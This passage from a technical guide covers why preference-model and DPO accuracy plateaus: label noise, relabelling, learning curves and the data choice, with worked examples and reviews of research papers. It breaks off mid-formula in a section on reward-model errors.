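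Filtering out pairs whose labels a model disagrees with removes many correct labels. If 10% of the 54,000 training pairs in the running example have wrong labels and the model orders 80% of pairs correctly, it will disagree with 4,320 of the wrong labels and 9,720 of the correct ones. More than two thirds of the rejected pairs are then correctly labelled, and those are the pairs the model has most to learn from. Relabelling the rejected pairs costs more than removing them but keeps them in the training set.

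A gentler filter removes pairs whose responses are similar. Shen and colleagues tested this while keeping the training set the same size. It often helped their 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones.

The greatest danger is applying the filter to the held-out pairs too. In the earlier breakdown by rank gap, removing all pairs of adjacent ranks would raise accuracy from 72% to 80% without any change in the model. A filter based on a second preference model can inflate accuracy even more. If the second model also scores 72% and shares 1,200 of the first model's 1,680 errors, dropping every pair it gets wrong would raise the first model's measured accuracy to 89%. The developer should filter only the training data and compare all runs on the same unfiltered test set.

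### Relabelling a sample

The most direct test for label noise is to have new annotators judge held-out pairs again. The best pairs to check are the model's confident errors, where it gives the rejected response a much higher reward than the preferred one. The annotators don't see the original label or the model's choice, and the developer counts how often they overturn the label.

The sample should also include pairs that the model got right, because some of those labels are wrong too. Correcting only the model's errors can only raise its score. The rates in this example are invented:

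| Held-out pairs | Number | Labels overturned | Wrong labels implied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors | 400 | 60% | 240 | +4.0 points |
| Other errors | 1,280 | 25% | 320 | +5.3 points |
| Correctly ordered | 4,320 | 5% | 216 | −3.6 points |
| All | 6,000 | 13% | 776 | +5.7 points |

The model's accuracy against corrected labels would be 77.7%. Relabelling 200 pairs from each group would give a margin of error of about ±7 points on the 60% and ±3 points on the 5%. The error on the 5% matters more because it applies to 4,320 pairs.

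A new panel of annotators can also be wrong. When annotators are evenly split on a pair, a majority vote of three will overturn the label half the time by chance. Requiring four out of five votes to overturn it reduces this to 19%.

If the overturned labels show no pattern, the noise is probably random. If the training labels come from the same process, about 13% of them are wrong too, and by the earlier rule, correcting them all would help about as much as having 1.8 times as much data. The developer can compare the price of correcting them with the price of about 7,000 new prompts. If most of the overturned labels favoured the longer response, more labels from the same annotators won't help until their instructions change.

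To relabel confident errors in the training set, the developer needs predictions from models that haven't memorised the labels. One way is to split the training prompts into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four.

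## What more data and larger models change

If cleaner labels leave accuracy at 72%, the dataset may be too small or the underlying language model too weak. The developer can tell these apart by varying the amount of training data and the model size, then plotting held-out accuracy against each as a learning curve.

### Drawing a learning curve

The amount of data should be measured in doublings, because each doubling often adds a similar number of points until accuracy nears its limit. In the running example, the developer could train on 1,125, 2,250, 4,500 and 9,000 prompts. Each smaller set should be a random sample of the next larger one, and each run needs a complete learning-rate schedule. All four models should be evaluated on the same test set. The three smaller runs together need 88% as much compute as the full one.

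A single training run can also seem to stop improving early, because the second half of an epoch only doubles the data the model has seen. At the estimated 1.1 points per doubling for OpenAI's summarisation data, accuracy would rise by 1.1 points over that half. The developer needs a difference of about 1.3 points to tell two checkpoints apart, so the curve would look flat even though more data would still help.

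One doubling is also too little to compare two separately trained models, which have to differ by about 1.8 points. A line fitted through all four sizes is more precise, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.6 points on the gain per doubling. These invented curves show what the developer might find:

| 1,125 prompts | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 9,000, larger model | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
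| 68.6% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 72.0% | 73.2% | too little data |
| 71.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 72.0% | 76.1% | model too weak |
| 71.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% | 72.0% | 72.2% | label ceiling, unsuitable data or a fault in every run |
| 73.4% | 73.1% | 72.6% | 72.0% | 72.4% | added data unlike the test, or with worse labels |

The last pattern is unlikely with random samples from one source but can appear when a developer adds data from another source. For the third pattern, estimating the accuracy ceiling from repeated labels helps separate the possible causes.

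Even if accuracy keeps rising with more data, collecting enough data may be too expensive. If accuracy rises 1.1 points with each doubling of the data, going from 72% to 80% would take more than seven doublings, or about 1.4 million prompts. At 3 points per doubling, it would take about 57,000.

A curve of accuracy against model size should use models from one family, because the choice of base model can affect accuracy more than size does. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on the same 26 million pairs and tested them on votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The Qwen3 models' accuracy rose from 65.3% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.6% at 8 billion, or about 1.4 points per doubling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reached 77.3%, which is 6.7 points above the Qwen3 model of the same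 size. The 13-fold increase in size within the Qwen3 family added only 5.3 points.

### More prompts, more responses or more labels

The developer can add data in three ways, each of which gives annotators about 36,000 more responses to read (more for the second, if they have to reread the old responses):

| Addition | Training pairs afterwards | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 new prompts with four responses each | 108,000 | new subjects and kinds of request |
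| Four more responses to each existing prompt | 252,000 | finer distinctions on the same requests |
| A second ranking of each existing prompt | 54,000, with two labels each | less label noise and a measure of agreement |

The 252,000 pairs are less varied than their number suggests, because they overlap heavily and cover only 9,000 prompts. They may therefore do little for new kinds of request. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compares similar options for search models, which learn to match queries with relevant passages. With a fixed number of labelled passages, using every query with one passage each gave better rankings than using a quarter of the queries with four passages each. A preference model needs at least two responses per prompt, so the comparison is loose, but it favours adding new prompts over adding responses to existing ones.

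More responses per prompt can help in a test set. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that, in simulations with a fixed number of comparisons, adding responses made test accuracy a better predictor of best-of-N sampling results. The benefit faded quickly as the number of responses grew, and there was no significant benefit for reinforcement learning. Second labels are also most useful in the test set.

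### Where more data stopped helping

Shen and colleagues plotted learning curves for the four datasets they also used in their label-flipping experiment. The datasets had between 30,000 and 200,000 pairs, and the models had from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The larger models gained less from each doubling of the data, perhaps because they had already learned more from ordinary text. SafeRLHF gave the largest average gains, between 2.4 and 4.7 points per doubling depending on the model.

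They also measured how much of each dataset a model needed to reach 95% of its final accuracy. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF. This measure may make HH-RLHF look more redundant than it is. If a model's final accuracy is 70%, the threshold is 66.5%. If it reaches that with a tenth of the data, it gains the other 3.5 points over 3.3 doublings, or about 1.1 points per doubling, which is no worse than the gain on the summarisation data.

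The gains rarely carried over to RewardBench, where the source of the data mattered more than the amount. At every size Shen and colleagues tested, UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety. They report that 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on safety. More pairs from one source mainly teach the model that source's prompts and preferences, so a developer should draw a separate curve for each kind of request that matters.

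Label quality can also determine whether adding data helps. Early in their project, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs and got no improvement over their starting model. When human annotators and language models had checked the pairs, scores kept rising as the data grew. Checks by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. The gain was 3.2 points when annotators also had written guidelines, search engines and other tools.

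Some models need very little preference data. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a judge that compares responses using written criteria. The judge improved as training examples increased from 1,000 to 3,000, then stayed level up to 20,000. The researchers think this is because the criteria leave the judge little to learn.

### WorldPM's 15 million pairs

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference models keep improving as they grow to 72 billion parameters. They took questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and paired answers with different net vote counts. This gave about 15 million pairs without paid annotation. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one epoch, using the Bradley-Terry loss and batches of about 10,000 pairs.

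They chose StackExchange after comparing it with Reddit and Quora. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs scored higher on every benchmark than one trained on the same number of pairs from either of the other two. Training on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics forum alone worked about as well as training on pairs from all its forums, so at least some of what voters reward carries over between subjects.

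The researchers then followed the loss on 12 test sets as the training data grew:

| Kind of test | Source of the correct order | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | planted errors, or answers that miss the point | falls | falls | falls |
| Objective (6 sets) | verified answers in maths, code, knowledge and following instructions | no improvement | falls slightly on two, rises on some harder ones | falls on all |
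| Subjective (3 sets) | Chatbot Arena votes, expert ratings and GPT-4 judgements | flat or rising | flat or rising | flat or rising |

On the adversarial tests and most of the objective tests that improved, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of data cut it by a similar proportion. The objective results also show that one model's learning curve isn't enough, because a developer who had only the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have concluded that forum data was useless for judging maths and code.

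In another of their comparisons, larger batches gave better results, up to 40,000 pairs. But every run had 256 updates, so the runs with the largest batches used 16 times as much data as those with the smallest, and the extra data could explain the gain. Liu and colleagues found no change in final performance when they raised the batch size from 256 to 10,240.

### Why the subjective tests stayed flat

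Wang and colleagues suspect that their training data and the subjective test reward different styles. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of held-out forum pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% where they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about level on the first group and rose slowly on the second. The model was learning to rely less on length, which would lower its score on a subjective test if the judges favoured long, heavily formatted answers.

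To test whether the judges' taste for style had been hiding progress, the researchers predicted each subjective label from the model's reward margin together with differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. If it had, the loss should fall with training after this adjustment for style. The adjustment made a growing difference on Arena votes and GPT-4 judgements, and with it the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on all but the GPT-4 set. But more training still didn't help, which the researchers leave as an open question. The adjustment barely changed the results on the expert ratings, where the loss had also been flat.

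Style therefore explains some of the difference between model sizes but not the flat curves. Growing margins can raise the loss while accuracy stays level, but they can't fully explain the flat curves either, because the adjustment also rescales the rewards.

Another possibility is that subjective labels are so inconsistent that the models had reached their accuracy ceiling. If so, no other model should do much better on the same labels. On the Arena votes, several did:

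| Model | Accuracy on Arena votes |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 million StackExchange pairs | 63.1% |
| Athene-70B, another developer's preference model | 66.4% |
| WorldPM, 72 billion, then trained on 800,000 chat preferences | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion, 26 million checked pairs | 77.3% |
| The same, plus pairs with corrected labels | 79.8% |

The first three figures come from Wang and colleagues and the other two from Liu and colleagues. The two sets are roughly comparable, because both teams tested an older model, ArmoRM, and got 60.2% and 60.6%. The Skywork training data came from more than 40 public sources, and any overlap with the test would inflate Skywork's scores. Even without the two Skywork rows, other models were 3 to 5 points ahead of the forum-trained one, so the ceiling on Arena votes wasn't what limited its accuracy. The comparison doesn't show whether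 the same is true for the expert ratings.

The most likely explanation is that forum voters and chatbot users want different things, beyond length and formatting. More forum pairs can't correct that, but training on them still helped. When the researchers then trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 7,000 expert comparisons, its style-adjusted accuracy on Arena votes was 66.7%, compared with 64.8% without the forum stage. With 800,000 chat preferences, the advantage shrank to 0.8 points. A developer with few labels could therefore train first on a large, cheap dataset and then on their own labels.

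### The sudden drop at 12.6 million pairs

After about 12.6 million pairs, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped abruptly, while its gradients spiked and then settled. Wang and colleagues call this "a moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. The run used each pair only once, so the drop can't have come from repeated pairs, unlike the drop Verhoeven and colleagues saw when their models began a second epoch.

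This drop happened once, in one run, and an easier stretch of data or a numerical disturbance might also have caused it. To test this, someone could restart from a checkpoint just before the drop, change the order of the data, and check whether the loss on a fixed held-out set also falls.

The event shows that loss doesn't always change smoothly, but it is weak evidence that training through a plateau will help. The training loss had been falling steadily beforehand, so the run was not on a plateau. The event also came after 233 times as many pairs as the running example contains. The developer in that example could keep training only by repeating the same 54,000 pairs, which risks overfitting.

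### What grows with the number of comparisons

A later paper, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), measured how much a language model's responses improve when a preference model selects them, rather than pairwise accuracy. This improvement grew steadily up to 300,000 comparisons. The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward.

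The researchers used a language model to generate 300 pairs of responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the large model labeled the pairs. They then trained preference models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, by adding prompts, so the results don't show what more responses per prompt would do. On 128 new prompts, each preference model picked the response it scored highest out of $N$, with $N$ up to 8,192. For each $M$, they recorded the highest average gain in true reward across the values of $N$ they tried.

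This peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest model, a curve of that form explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training sizes. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, which is too small a difference to choose between them. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ or $M$ fitted much worse, at 80.3% and 57.1%. For the two larger models trained on noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted significantly better than $\ln M$. The pattern also held, with a slightly looser fit, when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

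The form comes from a simple model in which true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. The best of $n$ random draws is at most about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the average, and $M$ comparisons can involve no more than $2M$ responses. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ limits how far selection or reinforcement learning may move the language model from its starting point. Under the fitted curve, the gain from increasing 150,000 comparisons to 300,000 is about three quarters of the gain from increasing 600 to 1,200. The gain per doubling therefore shrinks slowly, but each doubling requires twice as many new comparisons as the one before.

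Further data can be pointless because the limit $K$ caps the gain. Choosing the best of 16 responses corresponds to $K = \ln 16 - 15/16 = 1.84$, so the gain can't exceed 1.9 standard deviations however many comparisons the developer collects. The measured peaks are somewhat optimistic for practical use because the researchers used the true reward to find the best $N$. A developer would need new human judgements to find it.

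## Plateaus when a language model is trained directly on preferences

The developer in the running example could skip the preference model and train the language model directly on the 54,000 pairs. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Accuracy levels off in DPO runs too, but there are two ways to measure it, and one measure can stay below 50% while the other rises.

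### The reward that DPO implies

DPO starts from the goal of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, here called the reference model. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best language model for a reward $r$ gives each response the probability

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

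$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\ln Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO therefore uses $\beta\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. A response's reward rises as the model makes it more likely relative to the reference model.

Let $\ell = \ln\big(\pi(y^+|x)/\pi(y^-|x)\big)$ be a model's log-ratio for a pair, which is positive when the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The reward margin and the loss are then

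$$m = \beta\,(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\text{ref}}), \qquad L = -\ln\sigma(m).$$

Training can change only $\ell_\theta$, because the reference log-ratio $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant offset for each pair (*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, 2025).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses a loss with the same form as a preference model's, so label noise and overfitting affect both in similar ways. In simulations with randomly flipped labels, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a relative error of 0.632 in the parameters learned by DPO, compared with 0.381 for a version that gives unreliable pairs less weight.

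### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. It measures how often training moved the model towards the preferred response, compared with the reference model. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one.

A pair can pass the first test and fail the second. In this invented example, $\beta$ is 0.1:

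| | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred response | −100 | −105 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −90 | −103 |
| Log-ratio | −10 | −2 |

The log-ratio has risen by 8, so the margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.371, down from 0.693 at the start. The pair is now correct under reward accuracy but still wrong under ranking accuracy, because the trained model gives the rejected response about seven times the probability of the preferred one. Both responses have also become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to responses that no annotator compared. This doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability.

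The accuracy that the TRL library logs during DPO training is reward accuracy. At the first update, the trained and reference models are identical, so every reward margin is zero and the logged figure depends only on how the library treats ties. Ranking accuracy starts at the reference model's own ranking accuracy.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study reward accuracy under the name "contextual preference accuracy". They show that reward accuracy has the same ceiling as a preference model's accuracy, so the developer can estimate it from repeated labels in the same way. They also prove that reward accuracy falls short of this ceiling by at most $\sqrt{2\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the model's expected loss and the lowest possible one. This bound is loose, because a loss within 0.005 of the minimum still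 allows a shortfall of 10 percentage points. Such a loss also guarantees nothing about ranking accuracy.

### How far the loss must fall to correct a pair

The question of why DPO leaves so many pairs in the wrong order comes from Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They prove that the trained model ranks a pair correctly exactly when the pair's loss is no higher than $-\ln\sigma(-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ref}})$. For $\beta$ = 0.1, this gives:

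| Reference log-ratio | Order in the reference model | Loss at which the trained model's order is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | right | 1.313 or less |
| 0 | tie | 0.693 or less |
| −10 | wrong | 0.313 or less |
| −30 | wrong | 0.049 or less |
| −100 | wrong | 0.00005 or less |

A pair in the first row stays correctly ranked even if training moves it some way in the wrong direction. Ranking a pair in the last row correctly requires a loss so small that the model would probably have to memorise the pair.

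Large negative log-ratios arise easily because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If tokens in both responses have an average log-probability of −1, a preferred response that is ten tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a log-ratio of about −10. Preferred responses are often longer, and this alone can push ranking accuracy below 50%. Chen and colleagues also report a version of ranking accuracy that divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. They warn that this version may mean little in practice, because nobody knows how to sample responses from the length-adjusted probabilities.

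They measured ranking accuracy on samples of up to 1,000 examples per dataset. Zephyr and Tulu 2 are open models with 7 billion parameters that are available in versions from before and after DPO:

| Test pairs | Zephyr before | Zephyr after | Tulu 2 before | Tulu 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 46.2% | 46.5% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| HH-RLHF, adjusted for length | 49.5% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
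| AlpacaFarm | 41.5% | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, adjusted for length | 54.5% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 53.4% |

DPO changed none of these figures by more than 1.4 points, which is within measurement error. Most of the other models and datasets also gave results below 60%. The main exception was a synthetic dataset on which several models, including some without preference training, reached about 94% after adjustment for length.

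The same paper gives ranking accuracies of 1.2% to 3.5% on UltraFeedback. These look disastrous but require the exact order of four responses, which guessing gets right 4.2% of the time, so they aren't comparable with the pairwise figures. (Tied scores in UltraFeedback may also make an exact match impossible for some prompts.)

### Pairs that training rarely corrects

Released models may have been trained on different preferences from those in the test, so Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each. They followed 1,000 of the training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model and the current model ranked the two responses correctly.

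In one Pythia run, the loss fell steadily and margins grew. But at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked incorrectly. Most of the drop in loss came without any change in ranking, largely from wider margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting.

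A developer who tracked only ranking accuracy in this run would have seen a plateau almost from the start, even though the model was learning. If ranking accuracy stays flat while reward accuracy rises, the reference offsets are probably the cause, and more data from the same source is unlikely to remove them. If both are flat, the developer should check the labels, the optimiser and the data, as with a preference model. The learning rate needs separate tuning, since DPO runs often use much lower rates than those given earlier for preference models.

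The experiment used only one preference dataset and models that were small or old. It shows how DPO treats its training pairs, but not that every DPO run will leave the order unchanged.

### What a perfect run would do

Some pairs would stay in the wrong order even if the optimisation were perfect. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the first response and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the ideal margin is $\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$. Putting this into the formula for the margin gives the ideal log-ratio:

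$$\ell^* = \ell_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Chen and colleagues define idealised ranking accuracy as the share of pairs for which $\ell^*$ is positive. The same formula holds for reinforcement learning with the same penalty, so switching methods would not change the idealised accuracy.

Take a pair with a reference log-ratio of −10 and 80% agreement. The ideal margin is $\ln 4 = 1.386$, whatever the value of $\beta$:

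| $\beta$ | Change in log-ratio | Ideal log-ratio | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +13.86 | 3.86 | corrected |
| 0.5 | +2.77 | −7.23 | still wrong |

The ideal model corrects this pair only if $\beta$ is below 0.139. At $\beta = 0.5$, it has learned the preference exactly and its reward accuracy is perfect, but the penalty stops it from moving far enough to change the order. Lowering $\beta$ would correct more pairs but would also let the model drift further from the reference model.

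Chen and colleagues compared real models with this ideal on AlpacaFarm pairs that four people had judged. They computed the ideal at five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. The median of the five results was usually above 90%, while the models scored 40% to 54%. They call the difference the alignment gap and put it at 19 to 59 percentage points.

The gap is probably smaller than this. The ideal assumes perfect training on the test pairs, whereas the real models had to generalise to pairs they may never have seen. Four votes also exaggerate agreement. If 80% of people prefer a response, four raters will all choose it 41% of the time. When they do, the calculation treats agreement as about 99.9%, which at $\beta$ = 0.1 would move the log-ratio by 69 instead of 13.9.

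The lowest ideal figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At $\beta$ = 10, even a unanimous vote moves the log-ratio by only 0.69. Without the length adjustment, the reference models listed in the paper rank about 40% of AlpacaFarm pairs correctly, yet three of the four ideals are at least 90% at every $\beta$. For both to hold, most of the wrongly ranked pairs would need log-ratios between −0.69 and 0, which is implausible for whole responses because one unlikely word can make a bigger difference. The result that DPO corrects few of its own training pairs is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on this calculation.

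### Ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline response. GPT-4 judged 500 responses from checkpoints of the Pythia model. Both measures rose early in training. As the parameters moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

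In a second experiment, the researchers multiplied the reference log-ratio in the loss by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. At $\gamma$ = 0 the reference offset disappears, so the model can correct misranked pairs more easily. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together only when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more, which kept the model closer to its starting point. The researchers suspect that widening margins too far damages the writing ability a model acquires before preference training. Removing the reference model to get past a plateau in ranking accuracy could therefore make the responses worse. The evidence comes from one 2.8-billion-parameter model, and each win rate, based on 500 responses, has a margin of error of about 4 points.

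### When uneven comparisons reverse the order

DPO's derivation assumes that the language model can represent any set of probabilities. Real models can't, because adjusting the parameters for one response changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can therefore rank responses in the wrong order, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

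The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The model has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities in the ratio $e^{-\theta} : e^{\theta} : 1$. Making B more likely therefore makes A less likely. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so each response starts with probability 1/3.

| Comparisons of A–B, A–C and B–C | Method | A | B | C | Average reward |
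|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 10 | DPO | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | DPO | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| either | AuxDPO | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

When most comparisons are between B and C, the easiest way to lower the loss is to raise B above C, and this pushes A to the bottom. The average reward ends up lower than before training, whereas reinforcement learning with an accurate preference model would have raised it.

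Held-out accuracy can hide this failure. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model trained on uneven counts would agree with 64% of labels on test pairs in the same 5:5:50 proportions, while the better model trained on even counts would agree with only 36%. On a test with equal numbers of each pair, they would agree with 37% and 63% of labels, respectively. Using every pair from a full ranking, as in the running example, keeps the counts even within each prompt, but using only some of the pairs can make them uneven.

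AuxDPO, their remedy, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to each response's reward during training:

$$m = \beta\,(\ell_\theta - \ell_{\text{ref}}) + \delta(y^+) - \delta(y^-).$$

These numbers can account for preferences that the model can't express, but a constraint limits them to changes in reward that would leave the reinforcement learning solution unchanged. In the example, the constraint makes $\delta$ equal for A and B. Setting $\delta$ to 1.5 for A and B and to 0 for C puts A and B above C, so $\theta$ doesn't have to. With $\beta$ = 1, $\theta$ only has to put A above B by 1, which it does at $\theta = -0.5$, whatever the number of comparisons.

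A large model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so usually only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the constraint for the sampled responses. Gopalan and colleagues therefore replace the exact constraint with a soft penalty within each batch and keep the entries of $\delta$ from all becoming zero. Their proof doesn't cover this version, so only experiments support it.

They tested it on newer models than Chen and colleagues used. The table gives the change in ranking accuracy on RewardBench 2, as a percentage of the accuracy before training. The models were trained on either UltraFeedback or 80% of the benchmark, with the remaining 20% held out.

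| Model | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, AuxDPO | Benchmark data, DPO | Benchmark data, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +14.3% | +32.4% | +56.0% | +66.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +14.1% | +43.3% | +77.2% | +86.4% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | −8.2% | +18.4% | +55.1% | +65.3% |

AuxDPO did better every time, with the largest gains when the training and test data came from different sources, but it used nearly three times as much GPU memory as DPO in the 8-billion-parameter run. Ordinary DPO's large gains on benchmark data show that it can change many rankings when the training and test pairs are alike. This limits how far the Pythia result generalises but doesn't contradict it, since the models, data and settings were all different.

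### Preferences that no set of scores can fit

A larger model can reduce the problem that AuxDPO addresses, but it can't remove the limit that Wills and colleagues analyse, which arises when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Both DPO and ordinary preference models compare responses by subtracting one score from another, so their predicted log-odds must add up across any three responses. If A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds of 1 (73% of the time), then A must beat C with log-odds of 2 (88%).

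Suppose people choose A over C only 73% of the time. The log-odds around the triangle then add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. Wills and colleagues square this sum and average it over random triples to measure how far the preferences depart from Bradley-Terry. They prove that if all the probabilities are bounded away from 0 and 1, any departure keeps the loss above its minimum, no matter how large the network is.

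A departure from the Bradley-Terry model can leave accuracy unchanged. In this example, the closest fit has margins of about 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33. The average loss is about 0.01 higher than it could be, but all three pairs are in the right order. Only stronger departures, such as a cycle in which C beats A, make errors unavoidable. Failure of the Bradley-Terry model therefore explains a loss that stops falling better than it explains a plateau in accuracy. Wills and colleagues leave to future work a practical way to use data to estimate the size of the departure.

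### Choosing which responses to pair

Many DPO pipelines no longer use human rankings directly. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, a preference model scores them, and DPO trains on the highest-scoring response paired with the lowest. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested whether sampling more responses improves the result. They used prompts from UltraFeedback and scores from the preference model ArmoRM. GPT-based judging on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions, gave win rates adjusted for response length. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, these were:

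| Responses sampled per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Training loss fell as the number of samples rose from 5 to 400, but the win rate didn't improve. Its 3-point drop could be partly due to chance, but the three other models tested didn't improve steadily either. The win rate of one of them rose slightly before declining.

Drawing more samples makes the best and worst responses easier to tell apart. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 5 responses are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 400 are about 5.9 apart. The model mostly learns large differences from such data, as it does from best-against-worst pairs taken from a ranking. Xiao and colleagues explain the result as overfitting to outliers, and argue that a large gap in scores produces little learning signal. However, their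 calculation puts ArmoRM's scores into the DPO loss, where the margin actually depends on the language model's own probabilities and starts at zero for every pair. The learning signal therefore fades only once the model has learned to separate the responses.

They then kept the best of 400 responses as the preferred one and varied the rejected one:

| Score of the rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|
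| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% |
| 2 standard deviations below average | 49.1% |
| 1 standard deviation below average | 48.3% |
| Average | 48.2% |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 42.3% |
| 2 standard deviations above average | 28.4% |

Training worked best when the rejected responses were poor but not extremely poor. When the two responses in a pair were too close in score, the training loss stalled and the model learned little. Among datasets that differ in this way, a lower training loss mostly reflects easier pairs, so the developer can't use it to choose between datasets.

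For developers who can't generate hundreds of samples, Xiao and colleagues suggest using the best of all the samples as the preferred response and the worst of 5 random ones as the rejected response. Win rates generally rose as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, although Llama 3 8B Instruct's fell slightly after 100. They treat the worst of 5 as an approximation of a response 2 standard deviations below average, but in a normal distribution it is only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The rule probably works anyway because any rejected response between the average and 2 standard deviations below it gave almost the same result.

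## Whether higher pairwise accuracy gives better results in use

A preference model whose pairwise accuracy has stalled at 72% may be good enough for its intended use, and one that reaches 75% may give no better results. Pairwise accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but in use some errors make the results much worse and others have no effect. Which errors matter depends on whether the rewards are used to select responses or to train a language model.

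### Four responses and three models

Suppose four responses have true qualities of 3, 0, −1 and −2, and three invented preference models score them as follows:

| | A | B | C | D | Pairs right | Response selected | Starting speed of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 6 of 6 | A | 100% |
| Model 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 5 of 6 | B | 57% |
| Model 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 4 of 6 | A | 79% |
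| Model 3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 6 of 6 | A | 10% |

Model 1's one mistake makes best-of-N sampling return B, which is 3 points worse than A. If B's true quality were 2.9, the same mistake would make the returned response only 0.1 points worse. Model 2 makes two mistakes, but best-of-N sampling with it still returns A.

The last column is about reinforcement learning. It assumes a language model that starts out writing all four responses equally often and can adjust each one's probability separately. At the first update, average true quality rises in proportion to

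$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)(g_i - \bar g),$$

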